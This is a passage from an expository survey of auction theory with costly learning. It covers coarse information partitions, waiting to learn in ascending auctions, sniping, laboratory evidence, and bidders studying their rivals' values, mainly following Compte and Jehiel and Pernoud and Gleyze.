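| 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/9 | B | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Each bidder earns 4/27, or 0.148, and the seller receives 19/54, or 0.352. Welfare, the average value of the object to whoever gets it, is 35/54, or 0.648. If both bidders knew their values exactly, each would earn 0.167, the seller would receive 0.333 and welfare would be 2/3, or 0.667. Two free questions therefore give 89 per cent of the welfare gain that full knowledge would give over a random allocation.

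As in the game with values of 0 or 1, identical bidders must take different roles. Here the two roles pay equally, but both bidders earn less if they choose the same one. With both cuts at ½, each bidder earns 0.125 and welfare falls to 0.625.

The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which both bidders draw their cuts at random from the same distribution. That distribution cannot put positive probability on any single cut, because a bidder at that cut could then gain by moving slightly to one side or the other, for the same reason that copying is worthless.

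### Auctions with limited communication

*Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) arrives at the same cuts from a different problem. Its bidders know their values exactly but may send the seller only one of a few messages, for instance because the auction allocates a single packet of internet traffic and a full bid would take up too much room. With two messages each and values between 0 and 1, the best possible auction, even allowing random allocation, gives one bidder a threshold of 1/3 and the other a threshold of 2/3, and breaks ties in favour of the second. Its expected welfare is 35/54, or about 0.648, compared with 0.625 for the best auction that treats the bidders alike.

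Blumrosen and colleagues call the best thresholds "mutually centered", meaning that each is the rival's average value within the relevant range. The seller should give the object to a bidder whose value exceeds the rival's average value, given the rival's message. In the one-question game, that average is the rival's bid, so each bidder's self-interest leads to the same condition.

The equilibrium cuts match the welfare-maximizing ones because bidders with private values in a second-price auction keep exactly the value that their learning adds. Ozbek (2025), in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, showed that the welfare-maximizing learning choices are therefore an equilibrium, since any change that profited a bidder would also raise welfare, which is impossible at the maximum. This game has only one pair of equilibrium cuts, so that pair also gives the highest welfare.

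The payments do differ, since the favoured bidder in Blumrosen and colleagues' auction pays nothing when the rival sends the low message, whereas B pays 1/6 in the one-question game. B is willing to pay 1/6 because it knows only that its value is below 2/3, but a bidder who knew its value was 0.1 would refuse.

If each bidder divides the values between 0 and 1 into k cells, the mutually centered cuts are the multiples of 1/(2k − 1), alternating between the two bidders. With three cells, one bidder cuts at 1/5 and 3/5 and the other at 2/5 and 4/5. The welfare loss relative to full knowledge is 1/(6(2k − 1)²), compared with 1/(6k²) if both bidders use the same k equal cells.

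| Cells per bidder | Loss with identical cells | Loss with alternating cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0417 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.0185 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0.0104 | 0.0034 |

Two well-placed cells per bidder do as well as three that are the same for every bidder. Blumrosen and colleagues proved more generally that, for any fixed number of bidders with k cells each, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k² whether or not the auction treats the bidders alike. Unequal treatment therefore changes only the size of the constant. It matters more when many bidders have one bit each. If there are n of them and values are uniform, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n in the best auction but only to (log n)/n in the best symmetric one.

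### Why bids at a few points discourage fine learning

A's rival bids either 1/3 or 5/6, so A needs to know only whether its value is below 1/3, between the two, or above 5/6. Learning its value exactly would earn A no more than knowing which of these three cells it falls in. The third cell adds only 1/216, or 0.005, to the 0.148 that A earns with one question. Against a rival whose bid could be anywhere between 0 and 1, going from two equal cells to full knowledge was worth twice as much as this third cell. Coarse learning by one bidder thus makes coarse learning more attractive to the other, even when finer learning is free.

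The same effect causes a technical problem in models with a finite list of possible values. Suppose values are whole numbers, and every rival learns its value exactly and bids it. A bidder who cannot tell 4 from 5 bids 4.5. If the highest rival bid is 4, the bidder wins, which is profitable if its value is 5 and makes no difference if its value is 4. If the highest rival bid is 5, the bidder loses, but winning would not have been profitable at either value. Telling 4 from 5 is therefore worthless, so no bidder would pay to do it, and full learning cannot be an equilibrium at any positive cost.

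But if every rival merged 4 and 5 and bid 4.5, a bidder who could tell them apart would profit from winning at 4.5 when the object was worth 5. Neither full learning nor merging is stable, and Pernoud and Gleyze note in a footnote that bidders would have to randomise between the two.

Pernoud and Gleyze avoid this by adding a small noise term to each value, which each bidder learns for free. If the noise lies between −0.4 and 0.4, rivals' bids fill the ranges from 3.6 to 4.4 and from 4.6 to 5.4. A bidder with zero noise who doesn't distinguish a value of 4 from a value of 5 still bids 4.5, but may now pay 4.2 for something worth only 4, so it gains from telling the two values apart. Pernoud and Gleyze prove that if bidders can learn only about themselves and learning is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which all of them learn their main value exactly. The noise has no other role in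 their model. It represents the many small reasons why real bidders never know a rival's exact bid.

### Learning in any way at all

Partitions still rule out the inconclusive results common in real research, such as a test that catches most bad companies but also fails some good ones. Kim and Koh (2022), in *Auctions with flexible information acquisition*, let each bidder choose any signal about its own value, so bidders decide what kind of information to get as well as how much. The object is worth one of two amounts to each bidder, values are private and independent, and information costs are posterior-separable. They characterise the unique symmetric equilibrium and study how the cost of learning affects the auction, and how a reserve price affects learning and the seller's revenue.

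With two possible values, the problem is manageable because a single number, the probability μ of the higher value, describes everything a bidder knows. If the values are 0 and 1, μ is also the bidder's estimate. Choosing a signal then amounts to choosing a distribution of estimates, and any distribution is allowed as long as its mean is the bidder's initial estimate.

The case of two bidders, even odds and the variance cost shows how such an equilibrium works. Let c be the cost of learning the value completely, so that H(μ) = 4cμ(1 − μ). A bidder's gain from spreading its estimates out near a point x is proportional to the density of the rival's bids there, and the cost is proportional to −H″(x), which is 8c everywhere. If the density were above 8c at some point, bidders would spread their estimates away from it, and if it were below 8c, they would bunch there. In the symmetric equilibrium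 the density is therefore 8c over a range of width 1/(8c) centred on ½.

| Cost of learning completely | Each bidder's estimate | Each bidder's payoff | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | evenly spread from 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.458 |
| 0.25 | evenly spread from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.417 |
| 0.125 | evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| 0.0625 | 0 or 1 half the time, otherwise evenly spread between | 0.188 | 0.271 |

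Cheaper learning helps the bidders here and hurts the seller, as it did when two bidders had to learn everything or nothing. But flexible bidders always learn something, however expensive complete knowledge is, whereas the all-or-nothing bidders stopped learning once the cost passed 0.25. The flexible bidders' estimates also fill a continuous range, so their signals supply the randomness that Pernoud and Gleyze get from noise.

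There are also asymmetric equilibria. In one, at c = 0.25, one bidder learns nothing and bids ½, while the other buys a signal that moves its estimate to 0.25 or 0.75. The total payoff to the seller and both bidders, after learning costs, is 0.563, compared with 0.542 in the symmetric equilibrium.

This contradicts Ozbek's further claim that identical bidders can always reach the highest welfare by all learning in the same way. If they could, their common way of learning would have to be the symmetric equilibrium, which does not reach the highest welfare in this case. Ozbek treats welfare as linear in everyone's learning at once, but it is linear only in each bidder's learning when the others' learning is held fixed.

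Sellers may also want identical buyers to learn unequally. Yoon studies a seller who offers two identical buyers a menu of prices and chances of getting the object. Competition discourages investigation, so the seller may give one buyer priority, get that buyer to investigate closely and charge a high price after good news. But a buyer who investigates closely also gets bad news more often, and then there may be no sale. Yoon finds that the seller should favour one buyer when the price matters most and treat the buyers equally when making a sale matters most.

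### Reserve prices and information from the seller

A reserve price changes what is worth learning, because a bidder whose estimate is below it cannot win. Paying to tell such estimates apart is wasteful, so a bidder who can learn flexibly lets all bad news lead to a single low estimate. The bidder also avoids estimates right at the reserve, where a little more information would show whether the estimate should be above or below it.

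The reserve price also affects how much a bidder gains from learning. Suppose a single bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, can buy at a fixed price r. Knowing the value is worth r²/2 if r is below ½ and (1 − r)²/2 if it is above. This is only 0.02 at a price of 0.2, because the bidder would usually buy anyway, but 0.125 at a price of ½. Bidders have the strongest reason to learn when the price is near the average value. Shi (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition*, found that when bidders choose how much to learn, the best reserve price lies, under certain conditions, between the average value and the reserve that standard theory recommends.

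Sellers can also influence learning directly by deciding what to disclose. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026), the seller gives each bidder a free private signal, and bidders can then pay to verify their values. The option to verify makes the uncertainty behind each estimate matter to the seller, when otherwise only the distribution of estimates would. A bidder who knows the object is worth exactly 50 and one who knows it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 would both bid 50 without more information, but only the second has any reason to pay for it.

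Ozbek (2026), in *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning*, goes further by letting the seller assign what each bidder learns. The paper's example is the 2024 sale of AssetMark, a financial company, in which the five bidders who reached the second round got access to a detailed online data room. Bidders in the model privately know their starting probability of a high value and their cost of learning, and they report these before the seller decides who investigates what. In one worked example, tailoring the assignment to reported costs raises the seller's revenue, but tailoring it to reported probabilities alone does not. The model assumes that bidders cannot do research beyond what the seller assigns, which would be hard to enforce in a takeover.

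## When to learn one's value

A bidder can pay to learn their value before entering an auction, after entering but before making a sealed bid, or while an open auction is under way. A bidder who pays later knows more about the competition at the time of paying.

| When the bidder pays | What the bidder knows about the competition |
|---|---|
| Before entering | How many others might enter, and the distribution of their values |
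| Before a sealed bid | The distribution of rivals' values, and sometimes how many rivals there are |
| During an open auction | The price that at least one rival is still willing to pay, and often how many rivals remain |

Models of entry, such as Levin and Smith's, treat the cost of learning one's value as a cost of taking part. In Compte and Jehiel's *Auctions and Information Acquisition* (2005), anyone may bid for free, and learning is a separate expense that a bidder can postpone or avoid.

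### Waiting until one rival is left

Compte and Jehiel compare a sealed second-price auction with an ascending auction, in which the price rises steadily, bidders drop out for good, and everyone sees how many remain. The last bidder left wins at the current price. If all bidders know their private values, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest value in both formats.

The results differ when some bidders would have to pay to learn their values. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder who wants to learn must pay before finding out whether the rivals are strong or weak. Each additional informed rival makes learning less worthwhile, so when there are many, uninformed bidders don't learn their values and bid their estimates instead. In an ascending auction, they can wait for free and pay to learn only if most rivals drop out early.

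*On the virtues of the ascending price auction* (Compte and Jehiel, 2000) solves the case of one uninformed bidder whose rivals all know their values. Suppose the object is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to the uninformed bidder, learning which costs 0.1, and each rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder who learns that the value is 1 bids 1 and always wins, paying the highest rival value. A bidder who does not learn bids 0.5 and wins only if every rival's value is below 0.5. In a sealed auction, the average payoffs are as follows.

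| Rivals | Payoff if the bidder learns | Payoff if the bidder does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| 10 | −0.055 | 0.000 |

The bidder should pay to learn against one rival but not against ten.

In an ascending auction with ten rivals, the bidder should wait to learn its value until only one rival remains. If nine have dropped out by the time the price reaches p, the last rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between p and 1, so good news would bring an average profit of (1 − p)/2. Good news comes half the time and learning costs 0.1, so the expected gain from learning is (1 − p)/4 − 0.1, which is positive at any price below 0.6. The bidder therefore stays in until 0.6, even though its estimate is only 0.5, and leaves if two or more rivals remain at that price. Staying in above the estimate is safe because two rivals will almost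 never drop out at the same moment and leave the bidder with the object.

If only one rival is left at a very low price, the bidder should wait a little before learning. If the rival drops out in the next moment, the bidder saves the 0.1 cost of learning but loses p/2 on average from the chance that the item is worthless. The saving exceeds this loss until the price reaches 0.2. The bidder therefore learns only when one rival remains and the price is between 0.2 and 0.6.

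The benefits of waiting are small in this example. With ten rivals, nine drop out before the price reaches 0.6 in only about 5 per cent of auctions. Compared with the sealed auction, the chance to wait raises the bidder's average payoff by about 0.0007 and the seller's revenue by about 0.005, from 0.82.

Compte and Jehiel proved that with one uninformed bidder, total welfare is higher in the ascending auction than in the sealed-bid auction, whatever the number of rivals. In both formats, the uninformed bidder's average payoff equals welfare minus the average of the highest rival value. In the ascending auction, this bidder can learn at the start or never, as in the sealed-bid auction, but can also wait and decide later, so both the bidder's payoff and welfare are higher. This is consistent with Bergemann and Välimäki's result that the second-price rule gives bidders the right incentive to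 learn, because that result applies when bidders must decide whether to learn before finding out anything about their rivals.

### What happens to the seller's revenue

Compte and Jehiel proved that when several bidders may be uninformed, an ascending auction earns the seller more than a sealed-bid auction if there are enough bidders. More bidders learn their values in the ascending auction, and those who have not yet learned theirs stay in after the price passes their estimates, which raises the price the winner pays.

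In their numerical example, values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, learning costs 0.025, and five bidders already know their values. Before a sealed bid, learning is worth at most 0.024 to any other bidder, so none of them pays for it. In an ascending auction, the other bidders stay in until the price reaches at least 0.55, unless they have learned their values. If there are many of them, this alone raises revenue by at least 2.8 per cent.

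With few bidders, the seller may lose revenue. If an uninformed bidder faces one rival and discovers a low value, that bidder drops out early and the rival wins cheaply. Waiting to learn one's value is also risky for bidders whose rivals may be uninformed too. Two uninformed bidders might both wait until only they remain, discover low values, and want to leave at once. One would then have to buy the object at a loss.

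Learning must also be quick enough to finish during the auction. Where it takes longer, Compte and Jehiel suggest pausing the auction when two bidders remain and resuming it once those bidders have had time to investigate. A two-round sale can work similarly. In their version, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the two highest bidders advance and can investigate before bidding again. Second-round bids must be at least as high as the third-highest bid in the first round. This resembles the usual sale of a company, except that the first-round bids are binding and each finalist knows that only one rival is left.

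### When bidders see only the price

In Rezende (2017), in *Mid-auction information acquisition*, bidders in an ascending auction see the price but not how many rivals remain. Their costs of learning differ and are private. Rezende found a simple rule for the best moment to learn, which is when the price reaches the level p̂ that solves

c = ∫₀^p̂ F(v) dv,

where c is the cost of learning and F(v) is the probability that the bidder's value is below v. The right-hand side is the average loss that a bidder would avoid by checking the value before buying at p̂. For the bidder with a value of 0 or 1 and a cost of 0.1, it equals p̂/2, so the best moment is again at a price of 0.2.

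The rule does not depend on the rivals' strategies. Delaying for a moment saves the cost of learning and risks overpaying only if the last rival drops out in that moment, so the probability of that event cancels out. Rivals do affect whether learning is worthwhile. If they are likely to push the price far above the bidder's estimate, the bidder should never learn and should drop out at the estimate.

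Rezende simulated auctions in which initial estimates ranged from 0 to 1 and learning costs ranged from 0 to 0.05. The gains from allowing bidders to learn during the auction are largest when a bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and twice the estimate.

| Bidders | Seller's revenue | Welfare after learning costs | Each bidder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6.2% | +1.0% | −2.2% |
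| 3 | +3.3% | +0.4% | −2.7% |
| 4 | +1.5% | +0.2% | −1.8% |

In the other two cases Rezende simulated, revenue rises by 0.05 to 1.6 per cent. The gains shrink as more bidders join, although Rezende's proof that the ascending auction earns more applies only when there are many bidders, all with the same initial estimate.

Compte and Jehiel disagree with Rezende about whether seeing the price alone is enough to encourage learning. A rising price shows that at least one strong rival is still in, which is bad news, so it will not make learning worthwhile if it was not at the start. They conclude that an ascending auction with hidden exits leads to the same outcome as a sealed one when there are many bidders and learning costs each of them at least some minimum amount. Rezende's bidders behave differently because some have learning costs close to zero.

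Compte and Jehiel also point out that Rezende's bidders wait because they hope to win without ever paying to learn. A company that buys another without due diligence may have to do much of the same work afterwards to decide which businesses to keep and which sites to close. If the winner always has to pay to learn, even after the auction, a bidder who intends to learn has no reason to delay when exits are hidden. Seeing how many rivals remain still helps, because the bidder can tell when the chance of winning has improved.

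### Bidding late to keep a rival uninformed

A bidder who waits for the price to rise before learning can be manipulated by rivals who choose when to raise it. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, gives the example of Jeff, an eBay bidder who offered up to $2,100 for an amplifier. With five minutes left, the highest rival offer was $1,400. The price then jumped to $2,150. Jeff thought again and realised he would have paid $2,500, but by then the auction had closed.

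Rasmusen's model has two bidders, one who knows their value and one who must pay and wait to learn theirs. Each enters a maximum bid, which the site keeps secret and uses to outbid the other by as little as possible. The auction ends at a fixed time. The uninformed bidder starts with a low maximum and pays to learn their value only if the price reaches a certain threshold.

An informed bidder with a low value wants its uninformed rival to investigate. Without an investigation, the rival will bid the estimate and win, but an investigation might reveal that the rival's value is even lower than the informed bidder's. An informed bidder with a high value would rather outbid the estimate than risk the rival discovering a high value too. Suppose the rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.2.

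| Informed bidder's value | Average gain if the rival does not investigate | Average gain if the rival investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.385 |

Here, informed bidders with values below 0.8 should bid early to provoke an investigation. Those with higher values should make a small early bid below the threshold, then hold their main bid until it is too late for the rival to investigate, a practice known as sniping. They need the small bid because, if there were no early bids, the rival would infer that a strong bidder was hiding.

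The uninformed bidder takes this into account. The bidder should learn before the auction if learning is cheap, wait for the threshold if it is moderately expensive, and bid the estimate if it is very expensive. Sniping fails when each late bid extends the auction, as on Amazon's former auction site, because the rival then has time to investigate. Rasmusen notes that a seller can also prevent sniping, and may earn more, by requiring bidders to keep raising their bids or drop out.

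Rasmusen cites a comparison by Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels, in which 20 per cent of final bids on eBay came in the last hour, against 7 per cent on Amazon. This fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Bidders may wait to hide information about an object's common value, or to avoid sellers who secretly bid up their own items, and extending the auction after late bids, as Amazon did, would defeat those tactics too. When Roth and Ockenfels surveyed late bidders, 88 per cent said they had a clear idea of their value from the start. This is consistent with the model, in which snipers know their values, but the survey did not show whether their rivals were uninformed.

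*Bidding Dynamics in Auctions* (Hopenhayn and Saeedi, 2016) offers an explanation for late bidding that doesn't involve paid learning. In its model, bidders' values change during a long auction as plans change or alternatives appear, and nobody can withdraw a bid. Bidders therefore start below their current estimates and raise their bids later if they get the chance. In Compte and Jehiel's model, by contrast, bidders stay in even when the price is above their estimates, because anyone who drops out cannot return. Hopenhayn and Saeedi's model, fitted to eBay data, accounts for more than half of the tendency for winning bids to come late.

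### Learning that rivals can see

Rasmusen's early bidder provokes a rival with a visible bid, but learning may also be visible. Hernando-Veciana (2009), in *Information acquisition in auctions: Sealed bids vs. open bids*, gives the example of companies that drill exploratory wells before bidding for an oil field. Rivals can see the drilling equipment, even if they cannot see the results. When learning is hidden, rivals can respond only to what they expect a bidder to have learned, so the bidder cannot influence their bids by learning.

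With private values, seeing a rival learn does not change a bidder's best bid in a sealed second-price or ascending auction, because that bid depends only on the bidder's own estimate. It could still affect whether the bidder learns, if they see the rival's choice before making their own. In the 0-or-1 game between two bidders, with a learning cost of 0.1, a bidder who saw the other learn would no longer have a reason to learn. A bidder who could publicly rule out learning would lead the other to learn, and would gain 0.25 instead of 0.15.

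Learning that rivals can observe matters more when part of the value is common to all bidders. Outbidding a company that has drilled is a worse sign of an oil field's value than outbidding one that has not, so other companies have a reason to bid cautiously against the driller in a sealed auction. In an open auction, they can watch the driller's bidding and adjust their own. Hernando-Veciana found that the sealed auction encourages more learning about the common part of the value, and that the open auction, with enough bidders, encourages more learning about the private part.

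Learning about the private part of an object's value helps the object go to the bidder who values it most, while learning about the common part cannot raise its value to anyone. Hernando-Veciana concludes that visible learning may give sellers another reason to prefer open auctions.

### Do people wait before learning?

In a laboratory experiment, most participants did not wait. Gretschko and Rajko tested a version of Compte and Jehiel's model in *Excess information acquisition in auctions* (2015), and Rajko's *Topics in Behavioural Economics* (2012) gives the details of the experiment. The 120 participants each took part in 20 auctions against three computer bidders that always bid their true values. Each value was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Participants did not know their own value, but could learn it for either 2 or 8 units. Half took part in sealed second-price auctions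 and half in ascending ones, where they could see how many rivals remained and pause the price at any time.

Knowing one's value before a sealed bid is worth about 3.4 units on average against three informed rivals, so participants should always have paid to learn it when the cost was 2 and never when it was 8. In the ascending auction, they should have paid only when the cost was 2, one rival was left, and the price was between about 20 and 66.

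| Auction and cost of learning | Should have learned | Did learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, 2 | 100% | 88% |
| Ascending, 2 | 75% | 95% |
| Sealed, 8 | 0% | 59% |
| Ascending, 8 | 0% | 51% |

In the ascending auction with the lower cost, participants learned their value at an average price of 2, about four seconds after the start. In 97 per cent of these cases, at least two rivals were still in the auction. Even at a cost of 8, only 20 per cent of those who paid to learn their value did so with one rival left. By learning so early, participants gave up the main advantage of the ascending auction, and their behaviour changed little after the first two rounds.

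Participants who did not learn their value also bid too little. When learning cost 8, they bid 41 on average in the sealed auction, when they should have bid 50, and 37 in the ascending auction, when they should have stayed in beyond 50. Risk aversion could explain the low bids but not the excessive learning, because it would have made learning less attractive in the sealed auction. Gretschko and Rajko suggest that participants wanted to avoid regret. The experimenters told winners what the object had been worth, but did not tell losers who had not paid to learn. Participants could therefore regret paying too much, but not missing a good purchase.

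Because the computer bidders' strategies were known and fixed, confusion about what rivals would do is less likely to explain the failure to wait. But the experiment could not show how people learn when their rivals are also deciding whether to learn.

### Ascending auctions that hide the competition

*Explaining Early Bidding in Informationally-Restricted, Ascending-Bid Auctions* (Cho, Paarsch and Rust, 2024) gives a reason to prefer a sealed auction. It examines the format of online used-car auctions that a rental-car company held in Korea from 2003 to 2007, after an executive suspected dealers of colluding. Each auction lasted two minutes. Bidders could see only whether their own bid was currently the highest, not the other bids or the number of rivals. The winner paid their own highest bid.

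Cho and colleagues studied 533 auctions of Hyundai Avante XD cars. They expected fully attentive, rational bidders to wait until the last second, but the dealers bid early. A model in which bidders are sometimes distracted and find bidding a nuisance could explain the early bids, but not why the first bids were so high. Cho and colleagues predict that the company would have earned 12 per cent more from sealed second-price auctions.

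The result is consistent with Compte and Jehiel's. The dealers in the model already know what a car is worth to them, so they have no reason to wait and learn more. Two minutes would also leave little time to investigate, and the format hid the number of remaining rivals, whereas waiting is useful in Compte and Jehiel's auction because bidders can see that number. The 12 per cent is also a prediction from an estimated model, since the company never held the sealed auctions. When it later switched to ordinary open auctions, where dealers could see one another bid, prices were nearly 10 per cent higher than in the online ones, although this may be partly because more dealers attended.

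## Learning about rivals before learning about oneself

In a sealed auction, bidders can't learn about their rivals from the price in time to use the information, so a bidder who wants to know about them has to investigate. This can be worthwhile even in a second-price auction, where the best bid does not depend on what the rivals do.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 to a bidder, who can pay 10 to learn which. The only rival is equally likely to bid 50 or 110. If the rival bids 50, the bidder wants to win at either value, so learning the value is useless. If the rival bids 110, learning the value is worth 15 on average, because half the time it leads the bidder to buy something worth 140 for 110. A bidder who doesn't know the rival's bid therefore expects to gain 7.5 from learning the value, and should not pay 10 for it. But if the bidder can discover the rival's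 bid for 1, it can pay to learn its own value only when that bid is 110. The average gain is ½ × (15 − 10) − 1 = 1.5.

Strategic deliberation means spending effort to learn about a rival's value. A bidder may do this to predict the rival's bid or, as in this example, to decide how much to learn about its own value. The term comes from the computer scientists Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm, in whose work the bidders are software agents.

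### Computing a rival's value

Larson and Sandholm, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* (2001), studied programs that must compute the value of what they are bidding for. A haulage company's program, for example, has to plan truck routes to find out what a delivery contract would cost to carry out. The longer it computes, the better its routes become, and statistics on how quickly such plans usually improve help it decide when to stop. All the bidders have the same algorithms, so a program can also work on a rival's routes.

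The table shows whether bidders ever work on rivals' problems in equilibrium. "Yes" means that they do in some cases, not in all.

| Auction | Computing is free until a deadline | Every step of computing costs money |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | Yes |
| Descending (the price falls until someone accepts it) | Yes | Yes |
| Second-price | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes |

In the first two formats, a bidder wants to know its rivals' values to avoid paying too much. In the other two, a bidder who knows its own value doesn't need theirs, so a program with free but limited computing time spends all of it on its own problem. If each computing step costs money instead, the program can save money by stopping early, and knowing a rival's value helps it decide when to stop.

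For the second-price auction, Larson and Sandholm add that a program studies its rivals only if the results of computing are uncertain. If it can already tell from the statistics what a rival will find, it has no reason to repeat the rival's work. In an ascending auction, a program may study a rival to decide whether to drop out before working out its own value, even though the price reveals some information without any computing.

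These results show only that strategic deliberation can happen. Larson and Sandholm's *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions* tests how often it does, using a standard set of factory-scheduling problems and delivery data from a dispatch centre with 15 trucks. Two programs, each limited to two computing steps, competed for a contract under a second-price rule. Game-theory software then found all the equilibria.

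When a step on the rival's problem cost as much as a step on one's own, no equilibrium involved studying the rival. When it cost less, some equilibria did, sometimes even when the difference was small. In one series of scheduling auctions, a step on a program's own problem cost 100. Once a step on the rival's problem cost less than 97, that program studied its rival first in the only equilibrium.

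Larson and Sandholm warn that strategic deliberation might appear even when studying a rival costs as much as studying oneself, if programs could take more steps. The programs here had only a few possible results to tell apart, so they don't establish that studying a rival is worthwhile only when it costs less.

### An example with ten values

Pernoud and Gleyze show that a bidder with enough possible values will study a rival even when learning about the rival costs as much as learning about itself. In their example, two bidders compete in a second-price auction, and each value is equally likely to be any of ten numbers, say 1 to 10. The rival knows its own value and bids it. The other bidder knows neither value and pays λ times an entropy cost for information.

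Learning its own value fully costs this bidder λ log 10, or 2.30λ, using natural logarithms.

Alternatively, the bidder can start by learning whether the rival's value is above 5, which costs λ log 2, or 0.69λ. If it is, the bidder learns its own exact value if that value is 6 or more, and otherwise learns only that it is 5 or less. If the rival's value is 5 or less, the bidder learns its own exact value if that value is 5 or less, and otherwise learns only that it is 6 or more. Either way, half the time the bidder is left with five equally likely values, an uncertainty of log 5, or 1.61. Learning about its own value therefore costs (2.30 − ½ × 1.61)λ = 1.50λ, and the whole plan costs 2.19λ.

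The cheaper plan does not reduce the bidder's payoff in the auction. If the two values are in the same half, the bidder knows its own exactly and bids it. If the rival's value is in the upper half and the bidder's is in the lower, the bidder bids 3, the average of 1 to 5, and correctly loses. In the opposite case, it bids 8, correctly wins, and pays the rival's bid regardless of its own.

The saving depends on the number of possible values.

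| Equally likely values | Cost of learning one's own value fully | Cost of asking about the rival first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39λ | 1.73λ | −25% |
| 8 | 2.08λ | 2.08λ | 0% |
| 10 | 2.30λ | 2.19λ | 5% |
| 20 | 3.00λ | 2.54λ | 15% |
| 100 | 4.61λ | 3.34λ | 27% |

The question about the rival always costs 0.69λ, but the work it saves grows with the number of possible values. This fits Larson and Sandholm's experiments, in which the programs had too few possible results to make the question worthwhile.

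### Why bidders never become fully informed

Pernoud and Gleyze's full model has any number of bidders, whose private values are drawn independently from the same known distribution. Each bidder first chooses how finely to learn the highest value among its rivals, then how finely to learn its own, and then bids. The model assumes enough possible values, and a high enough cost of full learning relative to rough learning, that a plan like the one above costs less than full learning.

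They proved that even as λ approaches zero, the probability that a bidder fully learns its value stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

Suppose every bidder learned its value fully. All would then bid their values, and one bidder could switch to asking about its strongest rival first. It would win in the same cases and at the same prices as before, but spend less on information. Full learning is therefore not an equilibrium. Lowering λ doesn't change this, because it reduces the cost of both plans in the same proportion, so the plan that begins with the rival stays cheaper.

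A low λ makes bidders unwilling to risk a mistake in the auction for a small saving. They therefore choose the cheapest plan that avoids all mistakes, which Pernoud and Gleyze describe in their first main theorem. Each bidder divides the range of possible values into cells and finds out which cell contains its strongest rival's value. If its own value is in the same cell, the bidder learns that value exactly. Otherwise it learns only whether its value is above or below that cell. With two bidders and twenty equally likely values, the cells are roughly thirds of the range. With three bidders and fifty values between 0 and 1, the boundaries between cells are at 0.28, 0.5 and 0.72.

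The difference arises because bidders can learn about their rivals. When they can learn only about themselves, full learning is an equilibrium if information is cheap enough, and the seller then earns the average second-highest value.

### Why losing bids bunch together

The second main theorem is that with three or more bidders, the seller's revenue stays below that standard prediction by at least a fixed amount, however small λ becomes.

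Suppose three bidders have values from 1 to 10, and each first asks whether its strongest rival's value is above 5. If the values are 9, 5 and 1, the bidders with 5 and 1 both learn that they have a rival above 5 and that their own values are 5 or lower, so they stop there and both bid 3. The winner pays 3, but would have paid 5 if every bidder had known its exact value.

The loss is systematic. When exactly one bidder is in the upper half, which happens three times in eight, both losers bid 3, the average of their possible values. The second-highest bid sets the price, so the price is always 3, but the higher of the two losing values averages 3.8. The other cases don't change average revenue, so it is 5.2, compared with 5.5 when everyone is fully informed.

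The theorem requires at least three bidders because with only two there is one losing bid, and replacing it with its average leaves the average price unchanged.

The highest-value bidder still wins, so buyers gain what the seller loses. In Pernoud and Gleyze's numerical example, with thirty equally likely values, the seller loses about as much as it would by selling to fully informed buyers at a single fixed price instead of holding an auction.

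### How independent values lead to interdependent information

The bidders' values are independent, but the information each bidder gets depends on its rivals' values. In the three-bidder example, a bidder whose value is 4 will estimate it at 4 if both rivals have values of 5 or less, and at 3 if either has more. The rivals' values don't change what the object is worth to this bidder, but they change its estimate by affecting how much it finds out.

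The rivals have also investigated the bidder's value, so their bids may reveal something about it, and bidding one's own estimate is no longer sure to be best. There is no simple rule for what a bidder should infer. Pernoud and Gleyze point out that matching a rival's bid might be good news about one's own value at one price and bad news at another.

Several restrictions keep their model solvable. Signals are never wrong, and every cell is an unbroken range of values. Information also costs little, so two bidders who tie must have values in the same cell, and both will have learned their own values exactly. Neither then has anything to infer from the other's bid.

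They also assume that each bidder has a tiny probability of making a random bid. Without this assumption, a bidder who knew that a rival would bid at least 10, and did not want to win at that price, could bid 9.9 or nothing, since it would lose either way. Because the rival might make a random low bid, the bidder does best by bidding its estimate.

Pernoud and Gleyze relax some of the restrictions. Bidders who can choose the order in which they learn still start with their rivals' values. If they can switch back and forth freely, the best plan in the two-bidder example resembles a binary search. A bidder finds out which half of the range each value is in, stops if the halves differ, and otherwise splits the shared half and repeats. Bidders still don't fully learn their own values, and the seller still loses revenue.

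In another version, signals can be wrong. Each bidder knows from the start whether its own value is high or low, and rivals can learn only which it is. Rivals therefore never know anything about a bidder that the bidder doesn't know, so bidding its estimate is safe again. Both results still hold if enough uncertainty remains within the high and low groups.

The most important assumption in practice is that learning about the strongest of nineteen rivals costs no more than learning about a single rival. This may be reasonable for general market research, but not for studying companies one at a time. In Pernoud and Gleyze's simulations with a hundred possible values, bidders who must study all their rivals at once no longer do so when there are more than about eight bidders, and the revenue loss disappears. Bidders who can study rivals in turn, and stop at the first strong one, still study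 them in much larger auctions.

### An extra bidder or a reserve price

In 1996, Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that when bidders know their values, attracting one more bidder is worth more to the seller than setting the best possible reserve price. Pernoud and Gleyze find the opposite when bidders study their rivals, provided there are enough bidders and information is cheap.

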